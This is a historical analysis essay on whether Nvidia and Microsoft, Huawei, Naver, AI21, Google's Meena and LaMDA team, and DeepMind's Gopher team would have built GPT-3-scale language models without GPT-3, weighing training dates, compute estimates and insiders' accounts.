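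The silence is evidence that nobody else was close to publishing a similar model in May 2020. It is weaker evidence about what Microsoft would have done without GPT-3. A model with 50 billion or 100 billion parameters would have been an excellent showcase if GPT-3 had not raised the size record from 17 billion to 175 billion. GPT-3 may therefore have stopped Nvidia and Microsoft from publishing models of intermediate size, and delayed their next announcement until they could beat the new record.

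That announcement came in October 2021, more than 16 months after GPT-3. The two companies had jointly trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* says the collaboration was meant to improve how developers train very large models, and calls the model the successor to Turing-NLG and Megatron-LM. The project was still a demonstration of chips and software, though a much larger one.

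*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes the training run, which used Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 4,480 of the newer A100 chips. No single method of dividing the work was efficient at this size, so the team combined three. Eight chips inside a server shared each layer, as in Megatron-LM. Thirty-five servers each held a different group of layers and passed their results to the next server. Each copy of the model therefore took 280 chips, and several copies ran side by side on different text.

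The model processed 270 billion tokens, which works out to about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. At the fastest speed Smith and colleagues measured, with 3,360 chips, the run would take about five weeks, and a run with GPT-3's compute would take about 13 days. Turing-NLG's chips would have needed about a year for the shorter run. Nvidia had this new supercomputer of its own to show off and code ready to run on it, which is probably the best reason to expect a large Nvidia model around 2021 even without GPT-3.

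The model was better than GPT-3, though often not by much. With no examples in the input, it scored 76.6% on LAMBADA, compared with 76.2% for GPT-3. The gap was wider on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, where the model scored 78.2% and GPT-3 scored 60.5%.

At face value, the size extrapolations did well. The line from Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG predicts a model of roughly 270 billion parameters by October 2021, the line that starts with GPT-2 predicts over 900 billion, and the real model falls between them. But Nvidia and Microsoft reached that size in a single 31-fold jump, after 20 months without a larger model. Neither line predicts when the next model will come out, which is what matters for dating the first GPT-3-like model.

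GPT-3 also contributed a good deal to the jump. Smith and colleagues chose their learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the parameters, by extrapolating from the rates in the GPT-3 paper. They took their few-shot test settings from the same paper and filtered their text in a similar way. Part of that text came from a web snapshot of early 2021, so the final run must have started more than half a year after GPT-3 was published. Cottier saw no great change of priorities at either company, but he doubted they would have invested on this scale if GPT-3 had disappointed.

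If so, this particular model would have come later than October 2021 without GPT-3. A smaller model that still met Cottier's definition could have come sooner, for the reasons above. The best estimate for Nvidia and Microsoft is probably some time in 2021, though there is a real chance that they would have stopped at models below the threshold and not reached it until 2022 or later.

### PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Jurassic-1

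Three other companies announced models of about GPT-3's size in 2021, before Megatron-Turing NLG. If any of them had independently reached the idea of building a model that large, OpenAI's bet would have advanced the arrival of large language models by about a year at most, whatever Nvidia and Microsoft had done.

PanGu-α came first, in April 2021. The Chinese company Huawei built it with several partners, including Peking University and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports 207 billion parameters and a cluster of 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors, so a rival didn't need Nvidia's chips to work at this size. But Cottier estimates its training compute at 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's and half his threshold. For a model this large, that means training on about 40 billion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3. He is 90% confident that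 it was clearly less capable than GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues tested few-shot learning only on versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters.

Zeng and colleagues wrote that their choice of basic architecture was "inspired by GPT-3" and by their own preliminary experiments. They wanted a large Chinese model because OpenAI had given only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English.

The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021. It is unclear how fully Naver trained it. One database lists 5.4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute without a source, while Cottier's rough checks gave about 5 × 10²³. The lower figure implies about 44 billion training tokens and the higher about 400 billion. Cottier includes HyperCLOVA among his GPT-3-like models but gives only even odds that it was as powerful as GPT-3. Naver brought in a new supercomputer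 in October 2020, so training could have started then, five months after the GPT-3 paper. That left time to react to GPT-3, though companies usually plan such purchases well in advance.

Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, followed in August 2021. Cottier thinks AI21 finished training it in about June, and counts it as GPT-3-like. It has 178 billion parameters, within 2% of GPT-3's 175 billion, so AI21 was probably aiming at GPT-3. The company had raised a reported $34.5 million by then, which made training the model a major commitment. A start-up with those resources is much more likely to follow a success than to test an idea that Google had not pursued.

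AI21 also used Nvidia's Megatron-LM code. One of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high school student could have done it. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed therefore matter for dating the advance, both because they were early steps towards a rival model and because they made it easier for everyone else to build one. Both were made public before GPT-3, and presumably would have been made public without it.

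### Whether anyone discovered it independently

Cottier doesn't think independent discovery played a significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. He found twelve such models besides GPT-3 up to September 2022. Nine came before Meta's OPT-175B (May 2022), the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, and he classes all nine as incremental research, meaning small changes to an existing method.

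Cottier estimates that a capable team could have heard about GPT-3, trained something similar and published it in about four months, though he thinks this is probably too quick. A similar model published in the summer of 2020 would almost certainly have been independent, but none was. Every model from 2021 came late enough for its developers to have copied GPT-3, but the dates alone can't show whether they did.

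Part of Cottier's case is that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than expected from the trend. This is weak support, because most of that lead disappears when GPT-3 is compared with only the largest systems, and Cottier concedes that another team could still have independently produced the same unexpected result. The developers' own statements are better evidence, at least for PanGu-α and Megatron-Turing NLG. They are limited too, because a team that had started before May 2020 would still have read, borrowed from and cited the GPT-3 paper by the time it published its own.

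DeepMind's Gopher is the closest to an exception among Cottier's nine. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of its team, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then gave the work there an extra push.

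## Google's chatbot line: Meena and LaMDA

Google had a chatbot project under way before GPT-3, so at least one rival didn't need OpenAI to convince it that a large conversational model was worth building. The project produced Meena in January 2020, with 2.6 billion parameters, and then LaMDA, with 137 billion and slightly more training compute than GPT-3. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and published a paper about it in January 2022, well after the underlying model was finished. GPT-3 came out between Meena and LaMDA, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in size was Google's own idea.

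### From a side project to Meena

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, traces the project to about 2018, when Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot on the side. Google was interested in chatbots before then. It had hired the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil in 2013, and he went on to build several there.

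De Freitas published the first results under the surname Adiwardana, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The team asked whether a good chatbot needed hand-built parts, such as rules for managing a conversation, or just a bigger neural network. They trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, with up to seven earlier turns as context for each reply, and concluded that making the network bigger was enough.

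Google's team scored conversation with two yes-or-no questions. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to what had come before. The second question was necessary because a bot that replied only "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time. The average of the two percentages was 79% for the full version of Meena, 86% for people, and 56% for each of the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot. Among versions of Meena, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the score, and the team thought human-level conversation might be within reach if they could lower perplexity further. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google therefore had its own reason to train a better language model.

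However, Meena trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens counting repeats. (The estimate of 7 trillion from its compute is too low, because not every token passed through the whole network.) The team had to guard against overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Cottier's condition on data is meant to exclude a case very close to this one.

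### LaMDA before and after tuning

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the project LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team added ordinary web documents to its collection of conversations, bringing the total to 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times Meena's. The team also switched to the same general type of transformer as the GPT models. If training took six operations per parameter per token, the largest LaMDA model processed about 430 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Google had collected.

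| | Meena | LaMDA | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 137 billion | 175 billion |
| Tokens processed | about 10 trillion | about 430 billion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.12 × 10²³ | 3.55 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Chips | 1,024 Google TPUs | 1,024 Google TPUs | 10,000 Nvidia V100s |
| Days of training | 30 | 57.7 | 14.8 |

The name LaMDA refers to both a general language model and a chatbot made from it. Thoppilan and colleagues call the general model "PT", for pre-trained. It was trained only to predict the next token, and it meets Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model.

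To make LaMDA, Google collected thousands of conversations between crowd workers and the model, and had other workers rate the replies. The model learned to predict these ratings for its own candidate replies. It then dropped those it rated unsafe and ranked the rest, giving sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interest. It also learned to send questions to a search system, a calculator and a translator before answering.

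Tuning made a large difference. LaMDA's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time, and the team estimated that an untuned model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match that. When the models answered questions in the role of Mount Everest, people found 65% of the tuned model's replies helpful, against 18% for the pre-trained one. Greater size alone did little for safety. The tuning matters for the history of chatbots, but the relevant date for a rival to GPT-3 is when Google finished the pre-trained model, before this work.

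### When the large model was finished

Google researchers were using the 137-billion-parameter model at least five months before the LaMDA paper. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 16 August 2021) tested it on short Python problems. The paper doesn't call the model LaMDA, but it reports the same number of parameters and the same training set size, 2.97 billion documents and 2.81 trillion tokens. Given a few worked examples and 80 attempts at each problem, the model solved 59.6% of them. So by then Google had a general few-shot model and was using it for more than conversation.

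In September 2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* described fine-tuning a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 sets of language tasks written as instructions. Gwern Branwen's *‘LaMDA’ directory* lists seven papers from 2021 connected with LaMDA models.

A less certain sign came a month before the Python paper, when *Wordcraft* (Coenen, Davis and colleagues, 2021) presented a story-writing tool and described it as running on Meena. The tool's prompt for rewriting a passage contained seven worked examples of two conversational turns each, but the 2020 Meena could take only seven turns and 128 tokens of context. The tool was almost certainly using a later model under the old name. It ran on LaMDA by the time of *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022). *Wordcraft* gives no parameter count, though, so the 2021 version could have used something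 smaller.

Austin and colleagues would have needed at least a month or two for their experiments, which included fine-tuning the model and having people correct its programs. Training therefore probably ended by June 2021 and, since it took 57.7 days, began by April.

It is harder to say how much earlier it could have been. *GSPMD* (2021), which describes the software Google used to divide LaMDA among its chips, reports a test on a model with the same number of layers as LaMDA and almost the same size. The test reached 56.5% of the chips' maximum speed, the same figure as in the LaMDA paper. However, the measurements come from a December revision of *GSPMD*, so they are not good evidence that the design existed in May 2021, when the first version appeared.

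Patterson and colleagues left LaMDA out of their April 2021 survey of the energy used to train recent large language models, although training it took 451 megawatt-hours, nearly twice as much as Meena. Google hadn't announced LaMDA yet, so the researchers might have left it out even if the model was already finished.

The best guess is that Google finished training the model in the first half of 2021, though late 2020 is possible. If GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, as Cottier thinks, Google was about a year and a half behind. The Python paper came out 15 months after the GPT-3 paper, and the LaMDA paper came out 20 months after it.

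### Whether GPT-3 brought the larger model forward

Google could have trained a model like this sooner. At the speed they ran for Meena, the same 1,024 chips would have done the computation used to train GPT-3 in 84 days, so a run that started at the beginning of February 2020 would have ended before the GPT-3 paper came out. Google was also already writing software for very large models. *GShard*, published in June 2020, describes a sparse translation model with 600 billion parameters and a tool that automatically divides a network among thousands of chips.

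From Meena to LaMDA, parameters grew 53-fold but compute only 3.2-fold, so most of the increase in size came from using the compute differently. Scaling from GPT-3's size with Kaplan and colleagues' exponents implies that the compute Google used for Meena would have suited a model with roughly 80 billion parameters. Google could therefore have met Cottier's definition around the end of 2019 with the same compute.

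The team could have acted on Kaplan and colleagues' advice without seeing GPT-3, and Meena's own results were also a reason to build bigger models. Thoppilan and colleagues credit all three, writing that they were inspired by general language models such as GPT-3 and by the finding that chatbots improve with size. This is fair evidence that GPT-3 influenced them, but they were writing well over a year after its release, when any paper on a large language model would have cited it. It also doesn't show what they would have done without GPT-3.

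Shazeer is better placed to know. In a conversation published in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he recalled that De Freitas had called him in "back in 2019 or 2020", and that they then got the system running "on giant models". He had come to think that scale mattered more than the architectural improvements he had been working on. The Meena paper doesn't list him as an author, so he probably joined after most of that work was done.

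He doesn't mention GPT-3 as a reason for scaling up, but he had little reason to bring it up. By September 2023, he was running Character.AI, the chatbot company he and De Freitas had founded after leaving Google, and he was speaking on an investor's website. Since then, Google rehired him in 2024, and *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) reports that he is moving to OpenAI.

A memo he wrote at Google gives some support to his account. According to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, he predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. The article gives no date for the memo, but the old name suggests that he wrote it fairly early. If he wrote it before May 2020, one of Google's most accomplished researchers was already arguing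 for a much greater investment in chatbots without GPT-3's example.

A larger Google dialogue model therefore seems very likely even without GPT-3, but 137 billion parameters by mid-2021 seems much less certain. The team might have tried 10 or 20 billion first. That could still have been enough for Cottier's definition, because a 20-billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 830 billion tokens, less than a third of the text Google collected for LaMDA. But Google was also interested in sparse models, which don't meet that definition. A reasonable guess is that GPT-3 saved this team between three months and a year, and that without it they would have finished a comparable dense model between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The evidence would also fit a somewhat shorter or longer delay.

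If OpenAI had never scaled language models, this project would probably have lost less than most. De Freitas started it before GPT-2 came out, and Meena used Google's own architecture. Not having OpenAI's scaling-law paper would have hurt it more, because the team had been using its compute in nearly the opposite way to what the paper recommended.

### Why Google kept its chatbots to itself

Gaurav Nemade, the project's first product manager, told the Wall Street Journal that the team had wanted to release Meena, at least in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer later asked Google to give outside researchers access, to put the chatbot into Google Assistant and to offer a public demo. Fox Business reports that the Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't approve a public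 demo. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

Nemade worked on the chatbot until 2020, so he could know first-hand about the refusal to release Meena. A Google spokesman also confirmed that reviews had repeatedly barred the chatbot from wider release, so there is little reason to doubt this part. In October 2023, Nemade gave a longer interview to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Nemade blamed fear of bad publicity, especially after Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing Nazi slogans in 2016. Nemade was convinced that Google would have kept the technology unreleased if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act.

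That last claim is weaker evidence because Nemade had left the project before the decisions of 2021 and 2022, and probably before the 137-billion-parameter model was finished. He was also speaking after ChatGPT's success, when having managed its unreleased predecessor reflected well on him.

Mustafa Suleyman, who was then at Google and now runs Microsoft's AI division, recalls similar resistance in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. He says perhaps half the people at Google were harsh sceptics who worried that LaMDA would never be safe and would undermine the search business. He now competes with Google and has an obvious interest in making it look timid. Shazeer's explanation, that large companies face too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun, is also a good argument for funding his start-up.

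Pichai has the opposite interest, since he has to defend the decision. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports him saying that Google waited because LaMDA wasn't reliable enough. According to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, he has also suggested that in a different history Google would probably have shipped its own chatbot about nine months later. He knows more than anyone about what Google was planning, but nine months is a convenient estimate for him, and he was talking about a world in which GPT-3 had already existed for years.

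These people disagree about how long Google would have waited, but they all agree that it had a capable chatbot and chose not to release it. None of them describes Google refusing the team chips or stopping it from training a bigger model. So Google's refusals to release the chatbot are a very good reason to estimate a much later date for public access, but a poor reason to change the estimated date of the model itself. Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology, only in February 2023, in response to ChatGPT and at least a year and a half after finishing the large model.

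Without OpenAI, a Google model finished in 2021 or 2022 might have been known outside the company only from papers. Those papers would still have helped other laboratories, as the GPT-3 paper did. The people who built the technology could also have taken it elsewhere. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 because Google wouldn't release LaMDA, although Pichai personally asked them to stay, and their start-up opened a chatbot to the public in 2022. Without GPT-3, which had already made investors interested in language models, they might have found it harder to raise money.

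## DeepMind's Gopher

DeepMind was probably the first of OpenAI's rivals to have a better model than GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020. DeepMind trained on Google's chips, but at the time it chose its own projects. Its work on larger language models had apparently begun before the GPT-3 paper came out, so it might have built a comparable model anyway, though it is hard to work out when.

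### Building a model larger than GPT-3

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models, ranging from one with 44 million parameters to Gopher, the largest. They use GPT-2's design with two changes. The first is a simpler method of keeping the network's internal numbers in a steady range. The second is that the models track how far apart tokens are instead of their absolute positions, which lets them read longer passages than they were trained on. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

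Gopher trained on about an eighth of the text in MassiveText, a collection of 2.35 billion documents that DeepMind assembled by November 2020. The team adjusted the mixture to get the best results on later tests and settled on 58% web pages and 27% books, with news, computer code and Wikipedia making up the rest. GPT-3's mixture had 16% books. The team also filtered out low-quality, repetitive and duplicate text, and found that this improved the models.

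Gopher's parameters and the running averages needed for training took up 2.5 terabytes of memory, which is the capacity of about 160 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips at 16 gigabytes each. DeepMind fitted the model into memory with the methods of Microsoft's ZeRO and Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Gopher needed more than one of Google's 1,024-chip groups, so the team also put different layers in different groups. DeepMind didn't need OpenAI's help with this part of the problem, because Microsoft and Nvidia had described their methods in 2019.

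Gopher's training run took 920 hours (about 38 days) in November and December 2020 at a Google data centre in Georgia, so it must have started by about 23 November. Cottier estimates that it used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as GPT-3. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 5.0 × 10²³. Both figures are far above his threshold of 10²³ FLOP for a GPT-3-like model.

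### How much better it was than GPT-3

Gopher did much better than GPT-3 on tests of knowledge and reading. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and RACE consists of reading-comprehension questions from school exams. The last column gives the average for human experts on MMLU and the best score people could be expected to reach on RACE.

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | People |
|---|---|---|---|
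| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% | 89.8% |
| RACE, middle school | 58.1% | 75.1% | 95.4% |
| RACE, high school | 46.8% | 71.6% | 94.2% |

Rae and colleagues could compare Gopher with earlier language models on 124 tasks, and Gopher beat the best published result on 100 of them. Its gains were small in mathematics, logic and common sense. Megatron-Turing NLG, which had almost twice as many parameters, did slightly better on three well-known common-sense tests.

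Gopher was only 1.6 times larger than GPT-3, so some of its improvement probably came from better training text. But better text wasn't enough without size, since a 7.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same collection scored only 30.6% on the high-school reading test, where guessing gets about 25%.

Gopher thus undoubtedly counts as comparable. HyperCLOVA and PanGu-α, the first models of this size that other companies announced, are much less certain cases. DeepMind had finished Gopher months before either announcement, but outsiders could not have known that from its publications.

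### The year before publication

DeepMind published the Gopher paper on 8 December 2021, but Cottier estimates a nine-month delay, so it could have been ready around March. If it had been published then, Gopher would have appeared before PanGu-α and been the first published dense model larger than GPT-3.

DeepMind was secretive at least partly because it feared misuse. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher and the paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the model, its code and its data to reduce the "diffusion of objects that can cause harm if not aligned further." Cottier suspects that the company delayed the paper for the same reason. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, he writes that DeepMind has a comparatively strong history of keeping its work closed.

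Some of the nine months probably went on ordinary research, though. The paper runs to well over 100 pages and covers 152 tasks. It compares Gopher with Jurassic-1, announced in August 2021, and with Megatron-Turing NLG, announced that October. DeepMind also released two companion papers on the same day. One classified 21 ethical and social risks of language models, and the other described Retro, a model that looks up relevant passages while it writes. The announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), presented the three papers as a package. DeepMind could have published a shorter paper in March, but it wasn't necessarily withholding a finished one for the next nine months.

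The secrecy measurably affected what outsiders expected. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher's 60.0% is about halfway between the two, so on average they expected this score around the end of 2022, two years after DeepMind had finished Gopher.

The lack of similar publications in the rest of 2020 doesn't show that no other laboratory was working on such a model, since DeepMind was training Gopher by November. Another laboratory could have had a model under way in May 2020 without announcing it, although Gopher is the only known example that comes close.

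### What Irving's account settles

According to Irving, the people who later worked on Gopher started scaling up language models soon after Irving's move from OpenAI in October 2019, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push."

Their original purpose was safety research. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on language. In debate, two systems argue about a question and a person judges which is right. Other proposals have AI systems break a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. All of these need models that can follow human reasoning, so researchers can't test them on weak ones. The Gopher paper calls the development of safe AI "a central motivation" and lists these proposals, which fits Irving's explanation well. A team with this purpose had a reason to want better language models even if nobody had shown that they would make good products.

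Irving was in a position to know how the project began, and there is no obvious reason to doubt the account. The account makes it very unlikely that DeepMind got the idea of scaling up language models from the GPT-3 paper. It also means GPT-3 helped the project along, so Gopher would probably have come later without GPT-3.

This partly conflicts with Cottier's conclusion, in his summary for Rethink Priorities, that DeepMind lacked only the insight and got it from GPT-3. Irving's team seems to have had at least part of it already. Perhaps the people who controlled DeepMind's budget lacked it, which would explain why the push was "organizational".

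In that remark, Irving doesn't say how large a model the team was planning before GPT-3. Going from 100 million parameters to 5 billion would also have been a scale-up, but it would have left DeepMind far below Cottier's threshold. The five smaller models in the Gopher family don't help much in working out the planned size, because they were trained on the same November 2020 text collection as Gopher. They were probably built for comparison with Gopher and are not the models the team was working on a year earlier.

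The dates don't show whether DeepMind started early either. Gopher's training began between five and six months after the GPT-3 paper came out. Meta later built OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, in 78 days from start to trained model. Meta had better public software and GPT-3's published settings to follow, while DeepMind wrote much of its own code. Even so, a fast team could perhaps have started from nothing in June 2020 and been training Gopher by December. The evidence for an early start is therefore mainly Irving's word.

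In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, Jack Rae, the first-named author of the Gopher paper, recalled working on the training of language models "let's say 6 years ago", when models with 100 billion parameters or more were at an "alchemy stage" and countless things could go wrong. Rae was giving a rough date in passing, so the remark is weak evidence that DeepMind was working on models of that size in 2019, and the description would fit Gopher's training in 2020 just as well. The remark is better evidence that the engineering was difficult, and that a team without experience would have struggled to do it in five months.

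### Which "GPT-3" gave the push

Cottier points out that Irving didn't make clear whether "GPT-3" meant the paper, the publicity that followed, or inside knowledge of the model. These would have reached DeepMind at different times, and they have different implications for what would have happened without GPT-3.

Inside knowledge of GPT-3 could have reached DeepMind as early as October 2019, when Irving moved there from OpenAI, which had probably just finished training the model. In that case the push might have begun almost as soon as the project did, and the project's early start would be less independent of OpenAI than it looks. DeepMind would still have had this knowledge if OpenAI had never published GPT-3, but not if OpenAI had never built it.

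Rae suggested in the same interview that researchers need very little information to notice that a new approach is working. Rae was explaining why several companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at about the same time in 2024 and 2025. Rae added that the field now has far more people and computing power to react with. A rumour about GPT-3 would probably have had less effect in 2019, particularly on managers who doubted the approach.

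DeepMind had five to six months to act before training began if the push came from the paper, but only about four if it came from the publicity in July. Four months would mean that DeepMind had already done much of the preparation by July, since it had to finish collecting the text, write the software and test how to divide the model among thousands of cores. The later the push came, the less of the technical work it can explain, though it could still have been decisive in getting the chips.

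The GPT-3 paper seems the most likely source of the push. Researchers at DeepMind would have read it at once, and wouldn't have needed strangers' examples on social media to see that few-shot learning was important. DeepMind also trained Gopher on exactly as many tokens as GPT-3, which suggests the team had the paper in mind when it settled the final design. But the publicity may have mattered more to executives, so the push could easily have come from both.

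### Doubts among DeepMind's leaders

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had long doubted that language alone could produce intelligence. Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on almost three years of regular conversations with him. In a chapter excerpted in UX Magazine under the same title, Hassabis explains that he misjudged language models for two reasons.

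The first was the grounding problem, which is how a system that knows only words could connect them to the physical world. Hassabis used to wonder how much a reader of all of Wikipedia would understand about weight, or what happens to a dropped glass. He thought a system would have to act in the world, or in a simulated one, to learn such things. DeepMind had dismissed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" in its original business plan. Hassabis now thinks that language contains more of this knowledge than he expected, and that models also learn it from the people who rate their answers.

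Hassabis had also assumed that human behaviour was so varied that all the text on the internet would capture only a tiny part of it. He was surprised that some 14 trillion words turned out to be nearly enough. GPT-3 had succeeded with about a fiftieth of that amount, which was direct evidence against his assumption. Someone with his views in 2019 would have had a lot to learn from GPT-3.

These recollections are fairly credible, since he is admitting a mistake. But he gave them after ChatGPT had changed how people saw language models, and he was explaining his general outlook, not a decision to refuse Irving's team resources. He also said, on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, that almost everyone has been surprised by how far scaling has gone, including the people who first worked on the idea.

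A former DeepMind employee puts more weight on the company's culture. The essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written after ChatGPT came out, argues that DeepMind clearly had the skill and resources but was a poor fit for the project. Beating a Go champion or predicting a protein's shape is a clear goal, but nobody could say in advance what a language model had to do to count as a success. The work was mostly engineering, and a company that valued papers in leading academic journals had little reason to put its best people on it. It was also a large gamble, because in 2019 nobody could be sure that predicting internet text a little better would produce such useful abilities.

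DeepMind's spending fits this explanation. AlphaStar took about a third of GPT-3's compute and had the clear goal of beating skilled players, so DeepMind's leaders were evidently willing to pay for very large training runs when they knew what would count as success. Mallaby also writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force led by engineers, which is the same attitude the former employee describes.

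The essay explains why DeepMind didn't go first better than it shows how long DeepMind would have waited. Within about a year of GPT-3's training, DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model that also wasn't aimed at a single goal and used a mostly familiar design. Either GPT-3 had changed the minds of DeepMind's leaders, or their doubts had never been strong enough to stop a determined team.

DeepMind's continued reservations after Gopher succeeded are some evidence for the second possibility. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, reported that the company had done far less work on language than its rivals and had no plans to sell Gopher. Oriol Vinyals, one of the researchers on the project, told him that DeepMind didn't think "language or scale is the only way to go" and saw them as part of a broader portfolio. A laboratory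 can fund an approach without being convinced that it will lead to general intelligence. Hassabis's doubts therefore make a delay more likely, but they aren't a good reason to assume DeepMind would have waited for years.

### How long Gopher would have taken without GPT-3

Suppose that GPT-2 and the scaling laws still exist but OpenAI never builds GPT-3. The delay to Gopher would be shortest if Irving's team had already persuaded DeepMind to pay for a large model by the end of 2020, and GPT-3 only made the project bigger or a little easier to staff. In that case, Gopher would have arrived at most a month later, and possibly no later at all.

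This is more plausible than it may sound, because DeepMind didn't need to build anything as large as Gopher. A model with 56 billion parameters, a fifth of Gopher's size, reaches Cottier's threshold when trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's chips could have trained it in about a week, and managers who would refuse a team five weeks of computing time might grant it one. Cottier infers from Irving's account that DeepMind would "certainly" not have produced a GPT-3-like model earlier without GPT-3. That is too strong, since the team might have trained a smaller one in the autumn of 2020 if GPT-3 hadn't made it look unimpressive. It still seems unlikely, because Irving remembers that GPT-3 helped.

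More typically, the team would have had to prove itself first. It might have spent the end of 2020 training a model with 10 or 20 billion parameters, then used the results to ask for a larger one. This extra round could take two months to prepare, five weeks to train and two or three months to evaluate and discuss. The total is about six months, which matches Cottier's general estimate for DeepMind and Google. DeepMind would then have finished its model around the middle of 2021.

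The longest plausible delay is about 18 months. A delay that long would have required DeepMind's leaders to keep language models as a small safety project and give most of the chips to games, proteins and other work with clearer goals. The team could have done useful experiments on debate with models well below the threshold, and without GPT-3 it would have had no spectacular example to show its managers. But it would still have had the published scaling laws and a growing set of results from its own models. Chips would have become cheaper, and other companies would have been releasing larger models. All of this would very likely have persuaded DeepMind by the middle of 2022.

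| What happens at DeepMind without GPT-3 | Delay | Model finished |
|---|---|---|
| The team already has support for a large model | 0 to 1 month | December 2020 or January 2021 |
| The team first has to succeed with a smaller model | about 6 months | Mid-2021 |
| Leaders keep the project small | about 18 months | Mid-2022 |

An even longer delay is possible, but it would have little effect on the date of the first GPT-3-like model, because by then Google, Nvidia or Microsoft would probably have built one, and DeepMind would have been following them.

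The delay would probably have been near the short end of the range, perhaps three to nine months, because Irving was describing this particular project, while the evidence of doubt concerns DeepMind's general outlook. A shorter estimate seems too low, mainly because Irving mentioned the push unprompted, qualifying an account that otherwise stressed the team's early start. Without GPT-2 and the scaling laws as well, the delay would have been longer, since DeepMind had built on GPT-2's design and Irving had brought experience from OpenAI.

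If DeepMind had again taken a year to publish, the public would not have learned of a model finished in mid-2021 until mid-2022. DeepMind might have published sooner, because being first would have brought it far more prestige. But Irving's worries about misuse would have applied even more strongly to a model that nobody else knew how to build.

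## Google's general-purpose line: from T5 to PaLM

Alongside the chatbot team, other Google researchers were building large language models for general text tasks such as translating, summarising and answering questions. They produced T5 in October 2019 and three sparse models over the next two years. PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, followed in April 2022, almost two years after the GPT-3 paper. Google had enough chips to train a dense model of GPT-3's size much sooner, but these researchers kept choosing designs that needed less computing power, and the way the company allocated its chips made very large training runs hard to arrange.

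### T5 and the case for bigger models

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) treated every language task as turning one text into another. The user puts a short label such as "translate English to German" before the input, and the model writes out the answer, even if it is a category or a score. To train their model, T5, they deleted 15% of the tokens in a passage, in stretches of about three, and had it fill the gaps. They then fine-tuned it for each task.

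The T5 project was mainly a survey of existing training methods. The team compared them on a model with about 220 million parameters, then used the best combination to train models of up to 11 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3 processed. T5 set records on 18 of 24 tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests designed to be hard for language models, it scored 88.9, against 84.6 for the best earlier model and 89.8 for people. Raffel and colleagues considered the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important factor in their best results.

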